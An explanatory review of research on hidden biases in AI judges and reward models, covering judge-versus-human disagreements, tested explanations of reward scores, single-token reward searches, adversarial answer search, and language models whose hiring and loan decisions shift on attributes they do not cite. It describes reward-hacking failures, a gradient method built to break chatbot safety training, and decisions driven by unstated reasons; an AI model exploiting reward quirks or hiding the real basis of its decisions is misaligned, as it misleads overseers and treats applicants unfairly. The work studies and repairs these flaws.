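On the legal forum, two features had win-rate differences about 16 points higher for GPT-5.1 than for Reddit users: giving detailed, specific advice beyond telling the user to contact the police, and clarifying facts or formal processes instead of suggesting surveillance technology or lawsuits. GPT-5.1 also strongly disfavoured automated replies that pointed to outside resources, while users rated these replies highly. On the academic forum, GPT-5.1 favoured longer and more formal replies, but users preferred shorter, more casual ones.

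The abstract lists the preference for detail and formality in academic advice among the new trends, but the preference for long answers is already very well known. It also reports a new bias against legal advice to call the police or sue. The feature about the police doesn't support that reading very well, because it contrasts a detailed analysis with a reply that *simply* tells the user to call them. A judge that prefers detail would favour the analysis even if it had no bias against advice to call the police.

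GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users on only about 30% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. Reversing every human label would raise agreement to about 70%, the same as on the general pairs, so the labels may have been swapped by mistake. That would also explain why users appeared to favor automated replies. But Movva and colleagues found that users in a related Reddit collection preferred informal language and jokes, which fits the labels as they stand. Wedgwood and colleagues don't mention checking for a mix-up, and until someone does, it is uncertain which replies users on these two forums preferred.

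### Did annotators dislike sustainability?

A feature can predict people's choices without causing them. In Community Alignment, for example, Movva and colleagues found that answers emphasising sustainability and eco-friendly options had a win rate 34 points lower. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked, so the annotators were apparently rejecting irrelevant answers. A lack of concern for the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

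A scorer trained on these choices might still learn to penalise sustainability, even on questions where it matters. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if that feature doesn't cause human preferences.

The same doubt applies to every content feature in the table of judges' preferences, because Wedgwood and colleagues didn't test any of them by rewriting answers. Concrete answers, for example, may also be more accurate or better organised, and the judges may be responding to that. Comparing judges with people on the same pairs gives some protection, because it cancels out any hidden quality that affects both equally, but not one that influences judges more often than people.

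Rewriting a legal answer to replace the lawsuit with a formal complaint, while keeping the length the same, would show whether GPT-5.1's verdict changes. When looking for biases in reward models, He and colleagues keep a candidate only if the model disagreed with people about the original pair and the proposed reason also passes their two-way rewriting test.

With open models, researchers can intervene without rewriting anything. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the autoencoder into the reward model itself, so that the reward is a weighted sum of the active features:

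reward = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ

Here z is how active a feature is and w is its weight. Changing one weight changes the reward only for answers in which that feature is active. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted the weights of some safety features, the rewards shifted substantially on the targeted data and hardly at all elsewhere. This shows how a feature affects the reward, but the feature's description could still be wrong.

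*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a similar intervention to make existing reward models more robust. One test adds a warning to the better answer and a sentence calling the worse one helpful and safe, which can reverse the model's preference. Suppressing the features most activated by such edits substantially reduced the number of wrong preferences. The researchers designed the edits themselves, so the method repairs weaknesses they already suspected but doesn't search for unknown ones.

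Outside researchers cannot use either intervention on GPT-5.1, Claude or Gemini because they have no access to the models' internals. They have to test these models by changing the text.

### Which people should a judge agree with?

Movva and colleagues analysed seven collections of human preferences, including the three that Wedgwood and colleagues combined, and found that preferences often conflict between collections. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, but in HH-RLHF, an older collection from Anthropic, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. A judge that favours refusals more than LMArena's voters do might therefore differ little from HH-RLHF's annotators.

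The LMArena votes are also a poor standard for judging refusals. Many of the refusals that voters rejected were correct responses to toxic requests, and the winning answers often contained unsafe content. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values for this feature and trained a small reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, with no measurable loss on other subjects. So the judges may be right on the best-supported difference that Wedgwood and colleagues found between judges and people.

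Human choices were harder to predict than the judges' verdicts. Across the seven collections, the readable features reached an average AUC of 0.672, while a reward model trained on the same choices reached 0.766. The features captured about two-thirds of the available signal in human choices, compared with less than half in the judges' verdicts. If the verdict-trained networks' scores are reliable, AI judges are more consistent than people but harder to explain with a short list of features.

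Movva and colleagues also checked their features against explanations that some annotators had written. At least one of the four active features matched the annotator's explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. The difference is evidence that the features relate to people's reasons, although the high rate for inactive features shows how easily a vague description can match.

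Whoever chooses between the answers, this method can only detect preferences for features that vary between them, which Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to respond. Community Alignment's came from one model instructed to express diverse values, and they differ more in content. Neither dataset is likely to contain answers with triple spaces between words, which Wang and colleagues had a rewriter insert.

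## RewardExplainer: a model trained to say why an answer scored higher

Like Wedgwood and colleagues, He and colleagues start from existing pairs of answers, but they also edit the answers to test their explanations. They use the results to train RewardExplainer, a small language model that reads a prompt and two answers and gives reasons why one got a higher reward.

A separate explainer is trained for each of three open reward models: FsfairX, with 8 billion parameters; a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series that Wang and colleagues searched; and RM-Mistral-7B, which started as one of Mistral's chat models, according to its Hugging Face page.

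### Testing each reason in both directions

He et al. first give GPT-4o a set of 4,825 answer pairs, tell it which answer in each pair the reward model preferred, and ask it to explain why. They then train the explainer, a model from Alibaba or Google with 4 to 12 billion parameters, to imitate GPT-4o's explanations. At this stage the explainer can only guess, as GPT-4o does, because nobody has tested GPT-4o's explanations on the reward model.

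The explainer then proposes reasons of its own for 4,000 pairs, and each reason goes through three steps:

1. A language model checks that the higher-scoring answer shows the behaviour and that the lower-scoring one doesn't, or shows much less of it. It also picks out the phrases that show it.
2. A rewriter adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer. The reward should rise.
3. The rewriter removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring answer. The reward should fall.

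The explainer is then trained on the reasons that passed both tests and an equal number that failed, using direct preference optimisation, the method Lai and colleagues used on their judges. This makes it more likely to write reasons like those that passed rather than like those that failed.

Testing in both directions guards against one kind of unwanted edit. In the *RATE* experiment on FsfairX, GPT-4o corrected spelling without being asked. A rewriter that does this would raise the reward in both tests, making a false reason more likely to pass the adding test but less likely to pass the removing test.

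The method gives less protection when reversing the edit also reverses its side effect. Adding a behaviour usually makes an answer longer, and removing it usually makes the answer shorter. If a reward model scores longer answers higher, its scores would therefore support almost any reason that involves extra text.

A single edit can also change more than the feature it is meant to test. One user asked why waves are always on land, and the proposed reason was that the better answer invited the user to specify the type of wave. The weaker answer ended with an irrelevant question about waves on the moon. The rewriter replaced that question with one about which type of wave the user meant, and the reward rose by 2.47. Removing the invitation from the better answer lowered its reward by only 0.31. The reason passed both tests, but much of the 2.47 increase may have come from deleting the irrelevant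 question.

### More than half of the reasons fail

He and colleagues tested the trained explainers on 300 new pairs, with three reasons for each. A different model did the rewriting, so the explainers couldn't succeed just by exploiting quirks of the rewriter used in training. The table gives the share of reasons that passed both tests. The ranges cover the three explainers trained for each reward model.

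| Source of the reasons | FsfairX | Skywork 1.7B | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes from Jiang and colleagues | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| Explainer after imitating GPT-4o | 32–33% | 25–28% | 36–40% |
| Explainer after training on test results | 44–48% | 38–41% | 43–45% |

Training on the test results added 5 to 16 percentage points, so the explainers learned something about the reward models beyond what they had learned from GPT-4o's guesses. When He and colleagues trained one explainer with three random seeds, its pass rate stayed between 43% and 44.5%, and it beat GPT-4o significantly each time. But GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is a weak baseline. The researchers used the much newer GPT-5.5 to group their findings, but didn't report how well it explains rewards without further training.

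A reason passes if the reward moves even slightly in the expected direction, so a pass rate of 48% doesn't mean that 48% of the reasons are true. If an edit had no real effect, the reward would still move in the expected direction about half the time, and about a quarter of such reasons would pass both tests by luck. He and colleagues made some random edits to check the quality of their rewriting, but they don't report how often those edits moved the reward in the expected direction.

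Some reasons may also be wrongly counted as failures. Nearly all the percentages for FsfairX correspond to whole numbers out of 900, the total number of reasons for the 300 pairs. Reasons that never reached the rewriting step therefore seem to count as failures, as do those that the rewriter handled badly. This would explain how a fixed list could score below the 25% expected by chance.

Many of the other failed reasons probably describe real differences between the answers that don't affect the reward. He and colleagues gave a language model one reason at a time and asked which answer fitted it better. Given the trained explainers' reasons, the model picked the higher-scoring answer 82% to 92% of the time. So most reasons describe the higher-scoring answer correctly, but fewer than half hold up when somebody edits the text.

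The explainer's main attraction is that it can explain a new pair in a single step, with no rewriting, but any given reason it produces is more likely than not to fail the tests. Its reasons are better treated as candidates for testing, which is how He and colleagues use them when they look for biases.

### Six suspects from 50 pairs

To find biases in RM-Mistral, He and colleagues ran the explainer on 50 pairs of answers and kept the reasons that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model and people disagreed. GPT-5.5 then grouped and filtered these reasons, leaving six behaviours.

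One question illustrates all six. A user asks what accuracy to expect from a model after an update. The model used to reach 68% and should reach about 70% after the update, with a variation of about 2 points between runs. The plain answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

| Behaviour | What changes in the answer |
|---|---|
| Padding | A second sentence, starting "In other words", gives the 70% figure again |
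| Polished style | "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%." |
| Repeating the user's context | It opens with "Given the previous 68% accuracy and the expected improvement" |
| Broadening the scope | It adds that other measures, such as precision and recall, are also relevant |
| Assertive wording | "You should expect around 70% accuracy." |
| Precise uncertainty | It adds "with roughly 80–90% confidence" that the result will be close to this |

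The confidence figure is the most misleading of these changes, because nothing in the question supports it. The user gave a real measure of uncertainty, the 2 points between runs, so "68% to 72%" would have been more useful than any answer in the table.

It is unclear how much each behaviour affects RM-Mistral's rewards. He and colleagues don't give an average change in reward for any of the six, even in the appendix, and they print no rewards for the accuracy example. The behaviours therefore can't be ranked by effect or compared with the bias strengths that Wang and colleagues measured.

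The nearest thing to a size comes from a single pair about the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. Restating the equation, a simple case of repeating the user's context, raised the reward of one answer by 0.72, and deleting the restatement from the other lowered it by 0.47. The step-by-step working mattered more, since removing it cost 3.59 points. He and colleagues count a preference for ordered steps as a sign of real quality, but these steps lead to v = 24, and the correct answer is −1. (The other answer, v = 4, was wrong too.)

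The evidence for the six behaviours is also limited. If RM-Mistral disagreed with people on a quarter of the 50 pairs, about a dozen pairs would remain. With three reasons per pair and a 45% pass rate, around 17 reasons would support the six behaviours. A reason can also pass without explaining the disagreement, because a tiny change in reward is enough.

Not all six were unexpected, since the instructions for generating reasons already list possible shortcuts, including unnecessary length, redundancy, "prestige language" and confidence. Padding, polished style and assertive wording are on that list in some form, and repeating the user's context overlaps with another item, validation. Broadening the scope and precise uncertainty are the clearest additions.

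### Sounding certain and admitting uncertainty

The list includes both assertive wording and precise uncertainty, which seem to conflict. They may come from different pairs, since a firm tone could help with advice and a caveat with a forecast. Or the "uncertainty" may really be a claim of confidence, since "80–90% confidence" is a high figure. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) had already found that reward models favour high stated confidence whether the answer is good or bad. Changing the figure to 30–40% would help to settle this. If the reward still rose, RM-Mistral would be responding to the precision, and if it fell, the model would be responding to the confidence.

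A broader list of RM-Mistral's preferences contains a similar conflict. He and colleagues grouped the reasons from 100 pairs into 15 general preferences, including one for direct answers with few digressions and another for answers that go beyond the question into background and wider implications. The six suspects went through both tests, but the description of this grouping mentions no tests of the individual reasons. At the pass rates above, more than half of those reasons would have failed.

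### Training the behaviours out

He and colleagues then tried to repair the reward models. For each suspect behaviour, they took 500 pairs from a public set of preferences and had GPT-4o add the behaviour to the worse answer. They kept a pair only if a second check found that the behaviour was present only in the worse answer and that the better answer was still better. For RM-Mistral, 775 of an expected 3,000 pairs remained. They trained the reward model on these pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same total number of ordinary pairs.

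Two tests measured the effect. RewardHackBench, introduced in *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), has 967 test pairs covering 13 kinds of failure. In one kind, the worse answer to a legal question cites invented court cases, and in another it drops words such as "likely" and presents its conclusions as certain. The second test, JudgeBiasBench, comes from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. In most of its pairs for reward models, the worse answer was edited to add a feature such as length, assertiveness or specific detail. Both tests score a reward model by the percentage of pairs in which it prefers the better answer.

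| Test | Reward model | Before | Ordinary data only | With targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardHackBench | FsfairX | 70.22 | 74.77 | 77.84 |
| | RM-Mistral | 70.22 | 76.22 | 78.70 |
| | Skywork 1.7B | 76.94 | 77.56 | 77.97 |
| JudgeBiasBench | FsfairX | 62.59 | 65.13 | 70.41 |
| | RM-Mistral | 69.04 | 70.10 | 74.54 |
| | Skywork 1.7B | 75.77 | 76.36 | 76.64 |

Extra training on ordinary data alone accounts for most of the improvement on RewardHackBench, 4.55 of 7.62 points for FsfairX and 6 of 8.48 for RM-Mistral. The targeted data added about 3.1 and 2.5 points, or roughly 30 and 24 benchmark pairs.

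For Skywork, the advantage over ordinary data is 0.41 points, or four pairs, which is too small to count as an effect. Liu and colleagues tested the unmodified FsfairX and RM-Mistral on the same pairs and got 71.77 and 71.04, so a different setup alone can move a score by 0.8 to 1.6 points. The Skywork model started from a higher score and got fewer targeted pairs (528) than the others, which may be why it gained so little.

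The targeted data helped more on JudgeBiasBench, where it raised FsfairX's score by 5.3 points more than ordinary data did, and RM-Mistral's by 4.4 points more. However, many of the benchmark's pairs were made in much the same way as He and colleagues' training data, by writing a superficial feature into the worse answer. The result is therefore good evidence that a reward model can learn to ignore such features when they are added deliberately, but weaker evidence that it will ignore them in answers that chatbots write naturally.

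The targeted data made little difference to general ability on JudgeBench, the correctness test that BiasScope used. Compared with the unmodified models, FsfairX gained 1.7 points, while RM-Mistral lost 1.3 and Skywork lost 0.4.

### What the repair says about the six behaviours

Only the RM-Mistral rows bear directly on the six suspected behaviours, because He and colleagues compiled a separate list for each reward model and printed only RM-Mistral's. FsfairX benefited more from targeted data on both tests, but readers can't tell which behaviours its training data contained.

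The gains for RM-Mistral don't match the six behaviours closely either. The targeted data did 5 to 6 points better than ordinary data on each of flattering or overcautious answers, flawed reasoning and answers to the wrong question. It did about the same on polished answers that hide errors (75.1% against 75.7%), and 3 points worse on a category that includes heavy legal jargon, which is close to the "polished style" the training was meant to discourage. RewardHackBench is also a weak test of padding, because the two answers are almost equally long in the legal and policy pairs, which make up more than half of the test.

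The targeted pairs may have helped simply because they were harder. When the worse answer is made more attractive, the reward model has to rely on other differences between the answers, whichever behaviour made it attractive. Training another copy on six behaviours that RM-Mistral *doesn't* favour, or on a standard list of known biases, would show whether identifying the behaviours it does favour mattered. He and colleagues also don't report whether the repaired model rewards padding or assertive wording less than before, which would be the most direct check.

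Liu and colleagues got similar scores without searching for biases or retraining the model. A reward model of this kind computes the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in its final internal state. They took examples in which the model had scored a bad answer too highly, measured how its internal state differed between bad and good answers, and adjusted the weights to reduce the influence of those differences. Across all 967 pairs, their scores work out at about 80% for RM-Mistral and 79% for FsfairX, slightly above the results with targeted data. But their examples came from the same benchmark as the test and showed some of the same kinds of failure. The reward models trained by He and colleagues used none of the benchmark's examples, so they had to generalize to failures they had not trained on.

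## Scoring every possible one-word answer

The searches described so far can only find features that a language model proposes or that occur in existing answers. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) avoids both limits by restricting answers to a single token, so that every possible answer can be tested. Ten open reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as a complete answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

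### Why the search stops at one token

A model's vocabulary is the fixed set of tokens it can read. Reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. Many tokens are English words. Others are word fragments, words in other languages, emoji, pieces of code and control tokens.

Scoring 128,000 one-token answers at a thousand a second would take about two minutes. Two-token answers would take about six months, because there are 16 billion of them, and three-token answers would take 66,000 years.

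This search scores every possible one-word answer, so it doesn't need a proposer. It doesn't need a rewriter either, because there is no original answer to edit. However, it produces rankings rather than a list of biases. To find patterns in the rankings, Christian and colleagues read the top and bottom of them and used word lists that other researchers had already sorted by emotional tone or frequency. A person therefore still had to choose most of the features to test.

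In January 2025 they took nine models from the top 20 on the RewardBench leaderboard, plus the best model with 2 billion parameters. Six of the ten are built on Llama and four on Gemma, and the largest have 27 billion parameters. They repeated the search with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

### Love, freedom and the end of the text

The table shows four of the ten models. It lists their highest-scoring answers in order, leaving out repeats in other spellings, and some examples from the bottom 25.

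| Reward model | Best answers | Among the worst |
|---|---|---|
| GRM, Gemma, 2B | love, felicity, sonder, wonder, hope | words for rape and murder, "Hitler", racial slurs, "blacks", "pathologist" |
| GRM, Llama, 3B | freedom, love, life, connection, imagination | ".assertFalse" and other code, "jihadists", "homosexuals" |
| GRM, Llama, 8B | love, a control token that marks the end of a text, subjective, life, exists | "murdering", "Hitler", "Theft" |
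| Skywork, Llama, 8B | life, love, disputed, opinion, imagination | "opioids", "cigarettes", "Syria", "Venezuela" |

The placement of "love" at the top and "murdering" at the bottom was predictable. The end-of-text marker is much stranger, because a reader would see it as an empty answer. "Sonder" is a word John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The low scores for country names and ordinary words for groups of people were also unexpected.

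The same developer trained the first two models on the same preference data, but the first scores love highest and the second scores freedom highest. The first gives its lowest scores mostly to violence and abuse, and the second mostly to code. Christian and colleagues suggest that training to be harmless had more influence on the first model, and training to be helpful had more on the second. This is a guess, because they didn't examine the training data.

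### How far the models disagree

Christian and colleagues compare two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of item pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

The ten models' token rankings all correlated positively with one another, but the strength of the correlations varied widely. The clearest figures come from a second experiment, which used items from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they "rank higher". The site had collected 1.8 million choices about some 7,500 things, people and concepts, most with names longer than one word. The reward models scored the same items as answers to a slightly reworded question.

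The average τ between two reward models was 0.55, which means they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way. Between a reward model and the website's visitors, it was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics. The visitors' first choice, "Universe", ranked 320th on average in the models' lists.

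The visitors did not represent people in general well. They were volunteers, they saw pictures, and asking "which do you rank higher" is vaguer than asking which is the greatest. The disagreement between models is harder to dismiss, because all ten scored identical text. Developers who treat leading reward models as interchangeable are therefore taking a risk, at least on questions of taste.

### Asking for the worst thing instead

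When the question asked for the greatest thing, emotionally positive words got higher rewards than negative ones, as expected. Rewards also differed more between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, but only half the models showed this.

The second effect was that common words tended to get higher rewards. Christian and colleagues compare this to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like what they have encountered often. Because positive words are also more common in English, the researchers repeated the analysis with emotional tone held constant. The table lists how many of the ten models showed each effect.

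| Question | Sharper distinctions among words that match the question's tone | Higher reward for common words | Same, with tone held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best thing | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Christian and colleagues conclude that the frequency effect survives the correction. For "best", the number of models showing it falls from ten to two, though five show it for the near-identical question about the "greatest" thing. The evidence is better for "worst", where the positive tone of common words should lower their scores, yet eight models still show the effect. This is one of the less expected findings, because a reward model has no obvious reason to favour common words, but it's weaker than the abstract's "overvaluation of more frequent tokens" suggests.

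The framing result may matter in practice because people who label preference data usually mark the better answer rather than the worse one. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may leave reward models less able to tell a bad answer from a terrible one, the distinction safety training depends on. Nobody has tested this by collecting both kinds of label.

The scores for "worst" were also not simply the scores for "best" in reverse. Some answers, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", scored well on both questions. Many of the answers that scored badly on both were words for groups of people.

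### Words for groups of people

Christian and colleagues added together each token's scores for "best" and "worst". Among tokens in both models' vocabularies, "Jews" had the lowest total in the 2B Gemma model and "homosexual" had the lowest in the 3B Llama model.

A developer would want "Jews" to score low as an answer to the question about the worst thing ever. A low score on the question about the best thing isn't alarming by itself either, because no group of people is a sensible answer. But these words score surprisingly low, alongside slurs and words for violence. For the Gemma model, the lowest totals also include "Whites" and "Germans", so the model seems more likely to be penalizing the names of groups in general than those of minorities in particular.

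Christian and colleagues think that such words appear disproportionately in answers that people rejected as unsafe, and that the reward models therefore learned to penalise the words themselves. Earlier hate speech filters similarly flagged harmless sentences because they contained words such as "Muslim". Counting how often each word occurs in preferred and rejected answers would be a simple way to check this explanation for any model whose preference data is public.

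"Black people" came about 203rd with EloEverything's visitors but 6,591st on average with the models. This gap may exaggerate the problem, because a visitor who has to choose between "Black people" and "Sliced bread" has an obvious moral reason to pick the people, and that reason doesn't apply to a chatbot that has to name the greatest thing ever.

Tests with whole sentences give different results. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models, most of them reward models, and studied five in depth, including two of the ten above. In one test, each model scored two continuations of a short text, one that fitted a stereotype and one that contradicted it. Leading reward models tended to prefer the continuation that contradicted stereotypes about race or religion, but the one that fitted stereotypes about gender or profession. The average over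 all four kinds of stereotype was near zero, which hid both tendencies.

A reward model can give the bare name of an ethnic group a very low score and still prefer sentences that avoid racial stereotypes. Training against offensive content could explain both results, since it would penalise both the word alone and the insulting sentence. Gender stereotypes are often milder, and they are hard to detect from a list of the lowest-scoring words.

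### From one token to a full answer

Reward models learn from answers that are usually sentences or paragraphs long, so a single token is an unusual input. A chatbot would hardly ever write only ".assertFalse", so the top of the ranking matters more for training than the bottom. All the questions also concern one topic, and a reward model's preferences can reverse between topics, as they did with triple spaces.

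Christian and colleagues made a first attempt at searching longer answers with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method other researchers had invented to find text that breaks chatbots' safety training. It starts from an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the model's gradients to estimate which swaps will raise (or lower) the reward. It doesn't check every possible string, so it may miss answers that score even higher or lower.

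On the 2B Gemma model, "LOVE" alone scored about 4.6. Adding asterisks, which chatbots use to mark bold type, raised the score above 9. This formatting change had as large an effect as many of those found in the Skywork search. One of the highest-scoring longer answers ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", so an answer can score highly without being grammatical.

The lowest-scoring strings were again mostly code, and "Jews" appeared in some of them for both the "greatest" and "worst" questions. This fits the single-token results, but it comes from a handful of searches on one model. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't formally test the framing effect or the comparison with people on these longer strings.

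### Do reward models inherit their tastes?

In the first experiment, reward models built on the same base model tended to rank tokens similarly, but the effect of base model was hard to separate from that of leaderboard rank. The ten models formed only 45 pairs, and the three highest on the leaderboard were all built on Gemma.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed this up with better evidence in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They expanded the questions to 54 by combining three adjectives, three endings (such as "of all time") and three ways of asking for one word, in positive and negative versions. They then compared the same ten reward models on two sets of words from psychology. "Agency" words concern individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", and "communion" words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

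On positive questions, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on negative questions, as expected if they reflect values rather than a general preference for certain words. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The Gemma models' ten highest-ranked tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words. The Llama models' top ten also favoured communion, but less strongly, with an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

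The same split appeared in the base models, before any reward training. Both the original and instruction-tuned versions of Llama gave agency words relatively higher probabilities than the corresponding versions of Gemma did.

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early on, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Since only the starting model differed, it must have caused the remaining gap.

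Training on a larger dataset reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and 100,000 pairs didn't close that gap. A large gap also remained in an existing pair of models after more than 630,000 pairs, but their developer had used a training method designed to preserve parts of the base model. The newer Skywork model that Wang and colleagues searched was trained on far more pairs than any of these, and nobody has checked whether it kept any inherited preference.

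Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer, so this preference is a bias only in the sense that the favored answer is no better. It is troubling because it comes from the choice of base model, whereas developers expect a reward model to reflect the human preferences they collected. Neither study used these rewards to train a chatbot, so it is still unknown whether chatbots pick up the difference.

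### Failures without a name

Another way to get beyond single tokens is to build long answers one token at a time, using the reward model to steer each answer towards a scoring error. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) calls its version REFORM, which searches for good answers that the reward model scores too low and bad answers that it scores too high.

To find good answers that get low rewards, the search starts with a chatbot trained to give answers that people prefer. At each step, it picks one of the chatbot's five most likely next tokens, balancing low reward against fluency. The finished answer should still be good, however low its reward, because every candidate token comes from a well-trained chatbot. To find bad answers that get high rewards, the search uses a chatbot trained on reversed preferences and steers towards high rewards.

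Pathmanathan and Huang tried this method on two sets of preferences about harmful requests. It found more underrated good answers than random edits or the fixed list of attributes from Jiang and colleagues, but it had no clear advantage in finding overrated bad ones. They then generated such variants for 5% of the training pairs, added the misjudged ones with the correct labels, and retrained the reward model. The retrained model was more robust on average when another language model padded answers or repeated or misspelled harmful words. In the version for ACL, a language technology conference, they put the average gain in robustness at 35% to 45%. The retrained model's accuracy on ordinary pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

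The preference labels are a weak point. In the first printed example, a user wants to attack a bank's computers and manipulate prices, and both the preferred answer and the rejected one explain how to do it. When the original two answers are that close, it is hard to say that a reward model has misjudged a variation on them.

Even a clear mistake doesn't reveal its cause. If a reward model gives a careful refusal a very low score, the refusal might be too short, start with an apology, contain an unusual word or mention a group of people, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which of these is responsible. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that their method finds examples of failures but not the reasons for them. To identify a bias from these examples, someone would have to propose a feature that many failures share and test it on counterfactual pairs.

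## Hidden preferences in hiring, lending and admissions decisions

Like an AI judge, a language model that screens job applications reads a text, writes out its reasoning and returns a verdict. Irrelevant features of the text can sway that verdict. But the screening model accepts or rejects one applicant at a time instead of choosing between two answers, and the features can be facts about a person, such as gender. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for attributes that change such decisions but that the model doesn't give as reasons in its written reasoning.

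In this research, "bias" means any systematic shift in decisions linked to an attribute, whether or not that attribute ought to matter. A finding may therefore reflect discrimination or a sensible criterion that the model left unstated.

### From 30 applications to a list of suspects

The search covered three tasks: choosing whom to interview (1,336 résumés), approving loans (2,500 synthetic applications) and admitting students (1,500 synthetic applications). Seven models from 2025 made the decisions.

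For each task, the search sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts, and OpenAI's o3 reads three from each group. It then proposes attributes that might sway a decision and writes one instruction for adding each attribute and another for removing it. The proposing models in the Skywork search and BiasScope worked from rewards or mistaken verdicts, but o3 sees only the applications. Because it doesn't see the tested model's explanations, gaps in them can't limit the attributes it proposes.

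The prompt does steer them, however. It instructs o3 to consider what might influence "a malicious or biased human" and to pay special attention to factors that shouldn't matter, such as protected attributes. This made gender and race almost certain to be on the list.

GPT-4.1-mini then rewrites each application into a counterfactual pair. GPT-5.2 checks up to 100 pairs per attribute for other changes that could affect the decision, and the search keeps an attribute only if at least 75% of its pairs pass. This check removed 235 of 556 attributes before the main test. They included résumé length, the most familiar source of bias in AI judges, because the longer résumés also listed more duties and achievements.

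### Counting the decisions that change

McNemar's test, the statistical test in this search, uses only the pairs in which the decision changes. Take a made-up case with 1,000 pairs. In 70 of them the model accepts only the version with the attribute, and in 30 it accepts only the version without. The attribute raises the acceptance rate by 40 in 1,000, or 4 percentage points. If it had no effect, the 100 changes should split about evenly, so the test measures how far the split is from even:

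z = (70 − 30) / √(70 + 30) = 4

With a Bonferroni correction for 90 attributes, z must reach about 3.45, so this result would count.

The search starts with 200 applications and adds more at each stage. To allow for this repeated testing, it divides the final threshold by √t, where t is the share of applications used so far, which makes the early thresholds stricter. After a quarter of the applications, z would have to reach 6.9, so the made-up result would not yet count as significant. The search also drops an attribute if simulations show less than a 1% chance that it will ever reach significance.

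Another model, GPT-5-mini, checks whether the reasoning cites the attribute as a reason for the decision. Just repeating a fact from the application doesn't count. The search drops an attribute if the tested model cites it in more than 30% of its answers to the original applications, or in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. On 100 examples, GPT-5-mini agreed with the consensus of two human annotators 84% of the time.

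### What changed the decisions

The search found 52 biases, of which 46 concern gender, race, ethnicity or religion and six concern language. Many are variants of one another. In hiring, for example, six attributes concern gender and differ in whether the rewriter changes a pronoun, a first name or a job title. The ranges below cover all the models and variants.

| Task | Favoured | Models, out of 7 | Rise in acceptance, in points | Known from manual studies? |
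|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8–5.1 | Yes |
| Hiring | Black applicants | 5 | 2.7–5.1 | Yes |
| Hiring | Fluent Spanish | 1 | 4.0 | No |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5–2.8 | Yes |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0–6.0 | Yes |
| Loans | Religious minorities | 1 | 3.7 | Yes |
| Loans | Good English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 | No |
| Loans | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3–4.4 | No |
| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6–6.0 | Yes |
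| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6–5.8 | Yes |

The largest loan effect came from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In one pair of applications, a 55-year-old janitor reports an income of $156,564. Claude rejected the application that described him as Caucasian, citing possible fraud and an income inconsistent with his job. It approved the one that described him as African American, calling the same figure "a strong income level".

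Every gender result favoured women, and every result on race, ethnicity or religion favoured the minority. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but didn't test this. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had already found gender and race preferences on the same résumés by testing attributes they chose themselves. The effects they found were larger, at 6 to 12 points, which fits their finding that written reasoning reduces the bias.

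Arcuschin and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds because their strict thresholds exclude borderline cases. But as in the Skywork search, passing depends partly on chance, especially for candidates that pass early, so the measured effects of those that pass may be too large.

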